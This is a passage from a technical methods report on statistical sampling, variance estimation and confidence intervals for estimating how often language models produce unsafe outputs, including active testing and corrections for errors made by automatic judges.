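ESS = (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i², where a_i = c_i / p_i

The effective sample size equals m when all the weights are equal. In the simulation, it was 43% of m at γ = 1, 8% at γ = 2 and about 1% at γ = 4. A very low value is a warning, but the measure does not reflect the benefit of sampling more often where the risk is higher. For example, the Neyman allocation in the two-region pool has an effective sample size of 393, but its estimate is as precise as one from 930 random draws.

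Dobi and colleagues also tested less accurate scores by making the scores of violating and harmless items overlap more. This widened the interval by 27% under moderate drift and by 63% under severe drift. A worse score leads to a worse choice of sampling probabilities, but the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate because the estimator divides by the probabilities actually used. Even with severe drift, the interval was about 12% narrower than without any score.

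The effective sample size hardly changed during this drift, but the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. The dashboards therefore also track the number of violations. When Pinterest replaces the scoring model, it computes the estimate with both versions and checks that the results agree within their statistical uncertainty. An evaluator who changes surrogates can run the same check.

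These results come from large samples of content that people saw. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area, which is enough to detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the rate. A safety test with 500 judgements can tolerate much less variation in the weights.

### Active testing of language models

Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name active testing. An algorithm picks test items one at a time, favouring those where it expects a large error, then reweights the results. Earlier versions predicted the errors with a surrogate model that was retrained after every few labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) made the method practical for large models by using a small language model as the surrogate, with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and never updating it.

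The estimator is LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator. If the algorithm draws n items in total and selects the m-th with probability q_m, that item's loss gets the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

When all N − m + 1 remaining items are equally likely to be drawn, the term in square brackets is zero and the weight is 1. Items that the algorithm was less likely to draw get larger weights. The estimate is the average weighted loss over the n items drawn.

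Compared with random sampling, this typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50%, with a median of 32%. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target with 70 billion. The surrogate's own uncertainty was enough to guide the selection, so the target didn't have to run on the whole pool. This reduces the computation needed for safety tests.

The method failed on one combination of surrogate and target because some film reviews in the dataset were mislabelled. The 70-billion-parameter surrogate steered the selection towards items with extreme losses, and 75% of the 45 most extreme were mislabelled. Removing items with very high losses solved the problem. The equivalent risk for unsafe outputs is that a judge wrongly flags a response to a prompt with a low inclusion probability, because that false alarm gets the same large weight in the estimate as a real failure.

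Berrada and colleagues used only text classification and multiple-choice tasks, and they measured logarithmic loss, which can be very large for a confident wrong answer. An unsafe output always counts as 1, which leaves less room for oversampling to improve the estimate. One task involved hate speech, but the model only had to recognise it.

In a May 2026 paper on active testing, Liu and colleagues found that the approach did not carry over to models that write out their answers. They tested it on four question-answering benchmarks, one of which includes images. They first guided LURE by the surrogate's average uncertainty per token, but this did not beat random sampling on any benchmark. One reason is that uncertainty per token can reflect the choice of phrasing rather than the choice of answer. They then used semantic entropy, which groups the surrogate's answers by meaning and measures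 how evenly they are spread across the groups. LURE still failed, mainly because its weights became very large where the surrogate was confident and the target was not.

Their own method uses the same uncertainty to form strata. The surrogate answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest are divided into four by semantic entropy. The number of labels in stratum h is proportional to

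N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

where p_h is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. This resembles Neyman allocation with a large constant added. The square root is never above 0.5, so apart from rounding, no stratum can be sampled more than 1.67 times as densely as another.

This cautious rule needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same error. On one benchmark, 144 labels gave the same error as 200 randomly sampled ones. In a separate test on that benchmark, the rule's mean squared error averaged 83.7% of the error under random sampling, compared with 82.8% for the ideal Neyman allocation for these strata and 91.4% for sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. Spreading an equal-probability sample over the surrogate's uncertainty would probably reduce the error by a similar amount, about 9%. The unequal rates roughly doubled that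 reduction.

These are all accuracy tasks with answers that a program can check, so the percentages don't transfer to unsafe-output rates. Semantic entropy would also need replacing, because it is near zero both when the surrogate always refuses a prompt and when it always complies, though the risks are very different. A better signal would be the share of the surrogate's ten answers that a judge labels unsafe.

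### Using predictions in the estimate

Predictions can also enter the estimate directly. If s_i is a prediction of the outcome for every prompt in the pool, the estimator is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ s_i over the whole pool + (1/N) Σ (y_i − s_i) / π_i over the sample

The second term is an unbiased estimate of the average prediction error, so the total is unbiased for any predictions made without using the sampled outcomes. Survey statisticians call this total a difference estimator. A regression estimator multiplies the predictions by a coefficient b. This coefficient is usually fitted to the sample, which can introduce a small bias. Machine learning researchers call closely related methods prediction-powered inference.

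Using the predictions both to draw the sample and to correct the estimate doesn't double the gain. Suppose the evaluator predicts 15% for every prompt in the sensitive region and 0.56% for every other prompt. With a simple random sample, the correction reduces the variance by 10%, the same reduction as drawing 50 prompts from the sensitive region and 450 from the rest. If the sample already has that split, its average prediction matches the pool's average, so the correction is zero.

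In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap on three datasets of human preferences between model answers and on 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked for support in the cited evidence. They hid the human labels, let each method choose a quarter of them to reveal, and compared its estimate with the result from all the labels. Their reference method divides the items into ten groups by an automatic score, samples each group in proportion to its size, and makes no correction.

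For the preference data, these score groups reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38%. Corrections fitted to the preference data reduced the error by up to 38% without the groups, but after grouping, even the best possible linear correction removed only another 1.00% to 5.27% across the main tests. Grouping and correction therefore use mostly the same information, and a sample spread over the score should behave much like the grouped one.

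Unequal sampling can reduce error, but its results were erratic. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used the automatic scores to approximate Neyman allocation, the error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems and rose for the other six, with changes ranging from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher. In the worst case, the scores in the top group were almost all near 1, so the rule cut that group's sample from 25 labels to five, although 23% of the group's answers lacked support. The same problem could arise in a safety test if a surrogate scored nearly every prompt in a large group as almost certainly harmless.

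Making the scores more extreme before computing the allocation increased the error in 26 of 27 tests, while moving them towards the middle reduced the error in 20. These results support averaging score-based probabilities with equal ones, especially when nobody has checked the score against the target model.

An evaluator could also use part of the labeling budget on a pilot sample to learn where outcomes vary. For the question-answering systems, a pilot that used a fifth of the labels led to higher error than the scores alone in all 19 cases. Averaging the pilot-based and score-based allocations led to lower error than the scores alone in 17 of the 19 cases, but in only one of eight preference tests. These comparisons pooled the pilot labels with the later ones, which can bias the estimate because the pilot outcomes influence their own weights. Using old results from a similar model avoids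 this bias and leaves the whole budget for the main sample.

The best allocation for estimating one model's rate may also be wrong for comparing models. With 250 labels per system, the score-based allocation reduced the error for most of the 19 systems but identified the best system in 97.2% of simulations, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels, it chose the wrong system in 14% of simulations, compared with 10% for proportional sampling. When two models answer the same questions, part of their sampling error cancels in the difference, but a separate allocation for each model reduces the number of questions they share. Evaluators comparing several models should therefore probably run them all on one shared sample.

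### When a cheap judge has scored every output

Sometimes the model has already answered every prompt, a cheap automatic judge has scored every answer, and only expert judgement is expensive. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many expert ratings such a study needs. Let n* be the number needed without the judge, and let ρ be the correlation between the expert ratings and the best prediction of them from the judge's scores. With n expert ratings among N judged items,

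1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N − n)/n × (1 − ρ²)]

For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, a study with 2,000 judged items needs about 65 expert ratings. More judged items reduce this number, but never below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

Kim treats the items as a sample from a larger population, but for a fixed pool the variance ratio is 1 − ρ². A high ρ² is hard to achieve when outcomes are rare. Knowing only which region a prompt is in gives a ρ² of about 0.10 in the two-region pool, and the surrogate that flagged 600 prompts and caught 300 of the 400 unsafe outputs had a ρ² of about 0.36. A judge that reads the answers should achieve a higher ρ².

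Kim also considers rating more items where the judge is less reliable. This saves up to 12.9% of the expert ratings when ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in another, but barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. Both figures are for ratings that vary equally in the two groups. In the two-region pool, the variance of the outcomes is 23 times as high in the sensitive region as elsewhere, so unequal sampling can save much more. Mozer and colleagues' general rule for estimates that already use predictions is Neyman allocation with S_h replaced by the standard deviation of the prediction errors in each stratum.

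### Combining unequal probabilities with spreading

An evaluator can oversample risky prompts and spread the sample at the same time by following these steps:

1. Estimate the probability p_i of an unsafe output for every prompt, from earlier models' results or a surrogate.
2. Compute z_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)).
3. Average the score-based share with an equal share by setting π_i = n × (z_i / Σ z_j + 1/N) / 2. If any value exceeds 1, set it to 1 and rescale the others so that the total is still n.
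4. Run the local pivotal method with these π_i, using the predicted risk as the main coordinate and the embedding at a smaller scale.
5. Apply the Horvitz–Thompson estimator with the same π_i.

For a rate weighted by use, the evaluator also multiplies z_i by c_i and replaces 1/N in step 3 with c_i / Σ c_j.

In the two-region pool, this draws about 112 sensitive prompts and 388 others. Each sampled prompt represents about 18 prompts in the sensitive region and 46 elsewhere, instead of 40 everywhere. Spreading can therefore reduce the variance in the sensitive region even if risk is similar only among the nearest 18 or so prompts, as it may be in smaller groups of reworded attacks.

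Another reason to include the predicted risk as a coordinate is that prompts then compete for a place mainly with others that have similar weights. The variance depends on differences in y_i / π_i between competing prompts. Two unsafe neighbours with weights of 18 and 46 differ considerably in y_i / π_i, even though their outcomes are the same.

Active sampling methods that decide on each prompt independently can exceed the budget, which the local pivotal method cannot. Liu, Zou and colleagues tested one such method, RobustASI, on 19 question-answering systems, and it went over its planned budget in about 48% of runs. It had a lower error than its own version with uniform sampling for 18 of the systems, but a lower error than the simple ten-group sample for only four. The ten-group sample is therefore the fairer standard for judging any gain from unequal probabilities.

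Evidence for the full combination comes from work outside language models, such as a simulation in which Olofsson and colleagues added the local pivotal method to importance sampling. They used a perfect predictor, so a noisy risk score would give a smaller improvement. Pairwise exchange could replace the local pivotal method in step 4.

### Rare outputs from a single prompt

Importance sampling can also be applied to a model's outputs while the prompt stays fixed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, which keeps the estimate unbiased. This matched ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples,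 and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Such small probabilities can matter over many attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once with its most likely words, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts. Harmless-looking rewordings changed the probability for some requests by several orders of magnitude, so even close paraphrases may differ greatly in risk. The method reduces only the noise from generation, and it requires access to the model's weights.

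## Putting an interval around the estimate

An evaluator who finds 10 unsafe outputs among 500 should report a range around the 2% estimate, and the width of that range depends on the estimate's variance. For a simple random sample, a textbook formula estimates the variance from the same 500 outcomes. The variance is harder to estimate for a spread sample, which gains precision by avoiding pairs of similar prompts and so contains almost no pairs that show how much the outcomes of similar prompts differ.

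### Why the usual formula fails

The true variance is a sum over all pairs of prompts in the pool. The usual unbiased estimator, also named after Sen, Yates and Grundy, uses only the pairs in the sample and divides each contribution by the chance of drawing that pair:

v̂ = (1/N²) Σ [(π_i π_j − π_ij) / π_ij] × (y_i/π_i − y_j/π_j)², counting each sampled pair once

The evaluator has to know every joint inclusion probability π_ij, and none may be zero. The local pivotal method has no workable formula for these probabilities, and many are zero or nearly so for close neighbours. As Greene and Dasgupta explain, a pair that can never enter the sample together still contributes to the true variance but never to the variance estimate, so the estimate tends to be too low.

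The variance formula can fail even when the joint probabilities are known. In the baseline, ordered pivotal sampling draws one prompt from each block of 40, so two prompts from the same block never appear together. Prompts from different blocks appear together exactly as often as they would under independent draws, so every term in the formula is zero. The estimated variance is therefore zero for every possible sample, even if the true variance is as large as under simple random sampling.

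Another idea is to simulate the design many times and count how often each pair appears. Greene and Dasgupta tried this with samples of 50 from a pool of 500. With 500,000 simulated samples, the estimated variance was 168% too high on average. Most sampled pairs are far apart and practically independent, so they should contribute nothing, but small counting errors give many of them a positive contribution. A billion simulated samples would make the counts accurate enough, but generating them took about 15 hours. The problem gets worse in larger pools because each pair appears less often. In the baseline, 500,000 simulated samples would contain a typical pair only about 310 times, and the counting errors alone would add more than ten times the true variance.

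### Estimating the variance from sampled neighbours

The local mean estimator avoids joint probabilities by comparing each sampled prompt with the sampled prompts closest to it. Let z_i = y_i/π_i, and let z̄_i be the average of z over prompt i and its k − 1 nearest sampled neighbours. Robertson and colleagues use this version, written here for a rate:

v̂ = (1/N²) × k/(k − 1) × Σ (1 − π_i)(z_i − z̄_i)², summing over the sampled prompts

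If the inclusion probabilities are equal and k = n, every prompt is compared with the whole sample, and the formula becomes the usual one for simple random sampling. The smallest neighbourhood, k = 2, gives the nearest-neighbour form:

v̂ = (1/N²) × ½ Σ (1 − π_i)(z_i − z_j)², where j is the nearest sampled neighbour of i

With equal probabilities and outcomes of 0 and 1, this is easy to compute by hand. Let d be the number of sampled prompts whose nearest sampled neighbour has the opposite outcome. Then

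v̂ = (1 − f) d / (2n²)

Suppose 10 sampled prompts produce unsafe outputs, and the nearest neighbour of each is safe. These prompts add 10 to d. A sampled prompt is the nearest neighbour of one other prompt on average, so about 10 safe prompts have an unsafe nearest neighbour. With d = 20, the standard error is 0.62 percentage points, the same as for simple random sampling.

This is correct if the unsafe prompts are isolated in the whole pool, but they may only look isolated in the sample. In an earlier example, the unsafe prompts came in groups of 20, each filling half a block of 40, and spreading the sample cut the variance to 0.52 of its value under simple random sampling. The sample contains at most one prompt from each group. That prompt's nearest sampled neighbour comes from another block and is probably safe, so the estimator still gives roughly the simple-random-sampling variance.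 It can detect a reduction in variance when the risky region is broad and many sampled prompts within it are neighbours.

The variance estimate is also noisy when d is small. With 10 isolated unsafe outputs, the number of safe prompts that have an unsafe nearest neighbour can easily differ from 10 by two or three. This alone changes the estimated variance by 10% to 15%, which is more than the gain from perfect spreading in the pool with a sensitive topic.

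If the sample contains no unsafe output, every difference is zero, so the estimated variance is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. This almost never happens in the baseline, where the pool contains 400 unsafe outputs, but if it contained only 20, about six in ten samples would have none.

### Rebuilding the pool and sampling it again

Greene and Dasgupta's October 2026 paper proposes a model-assisted bootstrap, which estimates the variance by repeating the sampling on an artificial pool:

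1. Fit a Gaussian process to the sampled outcomes. This model treats the outcome as a smooth surface over the features plus independent noise, and predicts a bell-shaped distribution for every unit outside the sample.
2. Build an artificial pool. Sampled units keep their observed outcomes, and each other unit gets one random draw from its predicted distribution.
3. Draw 2,000 samples from the artificial pool, using the same design, features and inclusion probabilities as for the real sample.
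4. Compute the Horvitz–Thompson estimate from each sample.
5. Use the variance of these 2,000 estimates as the estimated variance.

The random draw in step 2 is essential. Greene and Dasgupta also tried giving each unit the average outcome predicted for it by a random forest, a common prediction method. The artificial pool then lacked the variation that the features could not explain, so the estimated variance was much too low.

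A simulation compared five variance estimators on an artificial pool of 500 units with two features. Each test drew 50 units and was repeated 2,500 times. The outcome was a smooth function of the features plus one of four amounts of noise. The column headings give the approximate share of the outcome's variance that came from the smooth function, and the entries give the average error in the estimated variance.

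| Estimator | 96% | 86% | 61% | 41% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbour | +36% | +26% | +19% | +15% |
| Stevens and Olsen's weighted neighbourhoods | +86% | +44% | +5% | −6% |
| Simulated joint probabilities | +168% | +90% | +23% | +5% |
| Simulated joint probabilities with a test | +14% | −8% | −27% | −31% |
| Model-assisted bootstrap | +1% | +5% | +8% | +6% |

The test in the fourth row checks whether each sampled pair appears together less often than it would under independent draws. If the difference is not significant, the method treats the pair as independent. This removes most of the false contributions but not the bias from pairs that never appear together. That bias grows with the noise, because neighbours then differ more. A variance estimate that is 31% too low makes the interval about 17% too narrow.

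Part of the nearest-neighbour error arises because Greene and Dasgupta's version omits the factor 1 − π_i, which is 0.9 in their test. Including it would lower the errors, which range from +15% to +36%, to between +3% and +22%. The rest arises because two sampled neighbours are usually farther apart, and so differ more, than the units that competed for a single place in the sample.

For rare unsafe outputs, the noisiest column is the most relevant, and even its 41% is optimistic, because knowing the sensitive topic explained only about 10% of the variance in the earlier example. In this column, the bootstrap has no clear advantage over Stevens and Olsen's older estimator, which the R package spsurvey provides. The two methods had about equally large biases, and the typical error of a single variance estimate was 26% for the bootstrap and 19% for the older method.

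The bootstrap's Gaussian model is also a questionable fit for unsafe outputs, because each outcome is either 0 or 1. At a 2% unsafe rate, a Gaussian prediction with the right mean and variance would fall below zero about 44% of the time. The variance might still be about right, since it depends on the overall spread and on how similar neighbours are. But Greene and Dasgupta tested only continuous outcomes with two features, and they list more features and more complex relationships as future work. A sample with no unsafe outputs would still cause trouble, because the model would be fitted only to zeros. A model that predicts a probability for each prompt and then draws a 0 or 1 seems more suitable, but it would need its own tests.

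### How often the intervals contain the true value

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Robertson and colleagues measured how often such intervals contained the true total in their Meuse soil test. They used the nearest-neighbour form for the local pivotal method and pairwise exchange. For the local cube method, they regressed on the balancing variables and compared the residuals within larger neighbourhoods.

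| Design | Cadmium, first setting | Cadmium, second setting | Lead | Zinc | Estimated variance divided by true variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pivotal method | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Local pivotal method | 94.3% | 93.6% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 1.04 to 1.31 |
| Local cube method | 91.2% | 95.7% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 0.83 to 1.65 |
| Pairwise exchange | 96.3% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 1.23 to 1.67 |

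The local pivotal method's intervals contained the true rate close to the intended 95% of the time. Pairwise exchange had a typical error 14% to 17% lower than the local pivotal method's, but its intervals were only 6% to 8% shorter because they were wider than necessary. The random pivotal method's variance estimates were almost exactly right on average, but its intervals still missed the true rate too often.

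Reliable intervals are harder to construct for rare 0/1 outcomes than for continuous measurements such as metal concentrations. In the baseline, the usual 95% interval for a simple random sample contains the true 2% rate in about 93% of samples. About nine in ten of the misses place the whole interval below the true rate, which is the worse direction of error for a safety test. These low misses occur when the sample contains five or fewer unsafe outputs, because the estimate and its standard error are then both too small.

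The justification for multiplying by 1.96 is a central limit theorem, which shows that the estimate approximately follows a bell curve in large samples. Chauvet (2015), in *Martingale central-limit theorems for pivotal sampling*, proved one for ordered pivotal sampling. The theorem has three main conditions:

- Every inclusion probability stays clearly below 1.
- Extreme values of y_i/π_i do not dominate the total.
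- The outcomes keep varying within the blocks from which the design draws.

Perfect features would violate the third condition, but the estimate would then have hardly any error. Rare outcomes are more of a problem. For equal probabilities and a small rate θ, with most of the variation inside the blocks, the error terms in Chauvet's proof shrink in proportion to 1/(nθ), where nθ is the expected number of unsafe outputs. The estimate's distribution is therefore no closer to a bell curve with 10 unsafe outputs in a sample of 5,000 than with 10 in a sample of 500.

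The theorem also assumes a fixed order, so it doesn't cover the local pivotal method. To make the theorem apply, an evaluator can arrange the prompts along a short path through the feature space and use ordered pivotal sampling. Chauvet and Le Gleut (2021), in *Inference under pivotal sampling*, develop a related approach that divides the space into cells and uses a simple variance estimator designed to err on the high side.

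### When the sample contains few unsafe outputs

If the sample contains no unsafe outputs, the evaluator can still report an upper limit on the unsafe-output rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends an upper 95% limit of 3/n for a complication not yet seen in n patients, where n is more than 30. For 500 prompts, the same rule gives a limit of 0.6%.

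The rule assumes independent trials, but it also holds for the local pivotal method with equal probabilities. Suppose the pool contains K unsafe prompts. As the method runs, follow the product of 1 − δ_i over these K prompts, where δ_i is each prompt's marker. The product starts at (1 − f)^K. It ends at 1 if none of the K prompts enters the sample and at 0 otherwise, so its expected final value is the chance of drawing none. An update that involves only one of the K prompts leaves the expected product unchanged, and an update that pairs two of them lowers it. Therefore

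chance of drawing no unsafe prompt ≤ (1 − f)^K ≤ e^(−fK) = e^(−nθ)

This is below 5% whenever θ exceeds 3/n. The argument doesn't depend on the features, and it still works when each prompt produces an unsafe output only with some probability. Computer scientists know the property from dependent rounding, a family of methods that turn fractions into zeros and ones while preserving their averages. *An Improved Approximation for k-median, and Positive Correlation in Budgeted Optimization* (2014) lists it as a standard requirement. Ordered pivotal sampling is one of these methods, and Chauvet notes that a computer scientist rediscovered it in 2001.

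When the sample is a large part of the pool and each prompt has a fixed output, the bound (1 − f)^K gives a tighter upper limit, where f is the fraction of the pool sampled and K is the number of unsafe prompts in the pool. Suppose we sample 500 of 1,000 prompts and none produces an unsafe output. If the pool contained five or more unsafe prompts, the chance of missing them all would be at most about 3%. The upper limit is therefore four prompts, or 0.4% of the pool, instead of 0.6%.

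Unequal probabilities weaken the limit, because all the unsafe prompts could be ones the design rarely draws. If the evaluator averages the score-based probabilities with equal ones, every prompt's inclusion probability is at least n/(2N), and the limit becomes 6/n, or 1.2% for 500 prompts.

If the sample contains at least one unsafe output, the evaluator can use the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Its upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of a count this low or lower, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of a count this high or higher. The table compares it with the usual interval for a sample of 500 from 20,000, with no adjustment for how the sample is spread. For a count of zero, the exact upper limit is 0.74% instead of 0.6% because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end.

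| Unsafe outputs among 500 | Estimate | Usual interval | Exact binomial interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.74% |
| 1 | 0.2% | −0.19% to 0.59% | 0.01% to 1.11% |
| 2 | 0.4% | −0.15% to 0.95% | 0.05% to 1.44% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.14% to 1.86% | 0.33% to 2.32% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.79% to 3.21% | 0.96% to 3.65% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 2.30% to 5.70% | 2.46% to 6.11% |

For counts above zero, the exact interval is probably cautious enough under the local pivotal method, but this has not been proved. Chernoff bounds, which limit the chance of an unusually high or low count, give a wider interval that is guaranteed to be cautious enough. *Assortment Optimization with Visibility Constraints* (2023) uses the fact that these bounds follow from the negative correlation in dependent rounding. The local pivotal method has the same negative correlation, by the marker argument, so the bounds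 apply to it too. With 10 unsafe outputs among 500, they give an interval from 0.7% to 4.2%.

Health statisticians adapt the exact interval to complicated survey designs by replacing n with an effective sample size, θ̂(1 − θ̂)/v̂. The CDC, the US public health agency, reports that this method works well for proportions near zero and is generally conservative. If the sample contains no events, the estimated variance v̂ is zero and the effective sample size is undefined, so the agency's statistics centre, NCHS, uses the actual sample size. An evaluator can do the same. The effective sample size is especially useful when unequal weights make the estimate less precise than one from n random draws.

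### When to ignore the gain from spreading

The cautious alternative to a neighbour-based estimate is to report the variance for simple random sampling. Chauvet and Ruiz-Gazen justify this for pivotal sampling in a fixed or shuffled order. On average, the usual variance estimator for independent draws is too high by n/(n − 1) times the reduction in variance that pivotal sampling achieves over such draws. That reduction is never negative, so the estimator is never too low on average.

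For the local pivotal method with equal probabilities and fixed outputs, the earlier limit on its variance, (1 − f)θ/n, leads to an equally simple rule. Because θ̂ is unbiased, the estimator

v̂ = (1 − f) θ̂ / n

is on average at least as large as the true variance, however badly the features match the risk. With 10 unsafe outputs among 500, it gives the familiar standard error of 0.62 percentage points. If outputs vary between runs, the evaluator should drop the factor 1 − f, which doesn't apply to generation noise.

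In practice, the choice can depend on the number of unsafe outputs in the sample:

1. With none, report the count and the upper limit of 3/n.
2. With 1 to about 20, report the exact binomial interval with the actual sample size.
3. With more, compute the neighbour-based variance too, but use it to shorten the interval only if earlier data on similar prompts also show a gain.

The limit of 20 is a rough judgement. Below it, the neighbour-based variance estimate depends on so few prompts that a lower value could easily be due to chance. The estimated unsafe-output rate may still be more precise than the interval suggests.

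### Replicate samples and repeated draws

Independent replicate samples offer a direct way to measure the variance. The evaluator draws R separate spread samples with the same design, computes an estimate θ̂_r from each, and reports their average θ̄. Its estimated variance is

v̂ = Σ (θ̂_r − θ̄)² / [R(R − 1)]

The variance estimate from independent replicates is unbiased for any design and any features, because it compares complete, independent results. If two replicates select the same prompt, the evaluator can reuse a fixed judgement.

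The disadvantage of replicates is that each smaller sample spreads less finely. If the evaluator divides 500 judgements among ten replicates of 50, each prompt in a replicate represents 400 prompts instead of 40, and different replicates can select close neighbours. Similarity within small groups of prompts then no longer makes the estimate more precise. Ten replicates also give only a rough estimate of the variance, so the interval needs a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96. Each replicate contains only one unsafe output on average, and such small counts don't follow a bell curve. Replicates are a better choice for a sample of 5,000, which gives ten replicates of 500 with about 10 unsafe outputs each.

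Parts split from one spread sample are not independent replicates, because the sampling design keeps their prompts apart. Their average therefore usually varies less than the formula for independent replicates indicates.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, found the same conflict between precision and evidence of precision in tests where models run each task several times. Suppose a test calls for five runs of each of 880 coding tasks, but the evaluator can run each task only once. If all five runs of each task would agree, one run per task gives the full test's exact score. But the evaluator can't know that they would agree, and any interval that is valid for every possible set of outcomes must be at least about one percentage point wide on average.

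One solution is to run a random subset of tasks twice and count disagreements. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, this gave narrower intervals than a uniform random sample of the same 1,100 outputs in 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

An evaluator could adapt this for spread samples by drawing a second prompt from some of the blocks. Pairs from the same block would provide the missing evidence about how much similar prompts differ. At a 2% rate, however, 50 extra draws would add only about one unsafe output, so this also works better with large samples or higher rates.

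### When the judge makes mistakes

All these intervals measure only sampling error, so the judge's mistakes need a separate correction. Let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, and q₀ its specificity, the share of safe outputs that it passes. The expected share of flagged outputs is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ, which gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical tests:

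θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the true rate is 2% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The judge correctly flags 1.8% of all outputs and wrongly flags another 1.96%, so the flagged rate p is 3.76%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms. The correction gives (0.0376 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.02, the true rate.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from outputs that people have also labelled. When the unsafe-output rate is low, the corrected rate is extremely sensitive to the estimated specificity. Suppose people label 200 outputs as safe and the judge wrongly flags 4 of them, which matches its true specificity of 98%. If by chance it had flagged 2, the corrected rate would be 3.1%. With 6 it would be 0.9%, and with 8 it would be negative.

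Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs that people labelled. For a spread sample, the first term should be the variance of the flagged rate under that design. With 500 judged outputs, m₀ = 200 and m₁ = 50, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a perfect judge. Even if the judge labelled all 20,000 outputs, the standard error would still be 1.1 points, so no sampling design could reduce it below that.

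Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the human labels unevenly between safe and unsafe outputs to make the interval as short as possible. For this judge and a 2% rate, the formula gives about 23 labelled safe outputs for every unsafe one. They also shift the estimated error rates slightly away from 0 and 1, so that they don't treat a judge as perfect just because it made no mistakes in a small calibration set.

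Other evaluations have had the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* examined whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. In its 2026 results, specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced the difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, but the interval around the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7.

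When unsafe outputs are rare, reviewing every flagged output avoids most of this uncertainty. In the worked case, the judge flags about 19 of 500 outputs. Reviewing them removes the false alarms, so the specificity is effectively 100% and the corrected rate is the confirmed rate divided by the sensitivity. With nine confirmed outputs (1.8% of 500) and a sensitivity of 90%, the estimate is 1.8%/0.9 = 2%. If the sensitivity comes from 50 known unsafe outputs, the standard error is about 0.67 percentage points, less than half what it was with 200 labelled safe outputs.

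The interval still depends on the judge catching most unsafe outputs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch, people confirmed 23 defects but the judge flagged nothing, so no correction based on the flagged rate could recover them. If a judge with a sensitivity of 20% flags none of 500 outputs, the upper limit on the unsafe-output rate is 3/(500 × 0.2), or 3%, instead of 0.6%.

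The judge's sensitivity and specificity can also change from one target model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judge quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen2.5. Using one set of error rates for both models could reverse their ranking and produce an interval that strongly supported the wrong model. These were tests of accuracy, but a safety judge could similarly miss more unsafe outputs from a model that phrases them less directly. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each.

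## Testing the gain on prompts that have already been scored

A neighbour-based variance estimate justifies a shorter interval only if earlier data on similar prompts also show a gain from spreading. No published study appears to have tested a spread sample of prompts for estimating an unsafe-output rate, so evaluators have to produce this evidence themselves. This takes little extra work if they have already run an earlier model on a whole pool and judged every output. They then know that model's true rate on the pool, and can draw thousands of samples from the old judgements to see how much the estimates vary under each design. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) tested their estimators on two fully scored datasets, a benchmark and the traffic of a deployed agent, in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*.

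### The replay

1. Take a fully judged pool and set aside the results of at least one model.
2. Use the other models' results to choose the embedding, the scaling of the features and the design. Write these choices down before going on.
3. Draw 10,000 samples of the planned size under each design. For each sample, compute the Horvitz–Thompson estimate from the outcomes of the model that was set aside.
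4. Compare the average of the estimates with the true rate, and divide their variance by the variance under simple random sampling.

The usual formula gives the variance under simple random sampling. The simulation is needed for designs such as the local pivotal method, whose joint inclusion probabilities Greene and Dasgupta call intractable.

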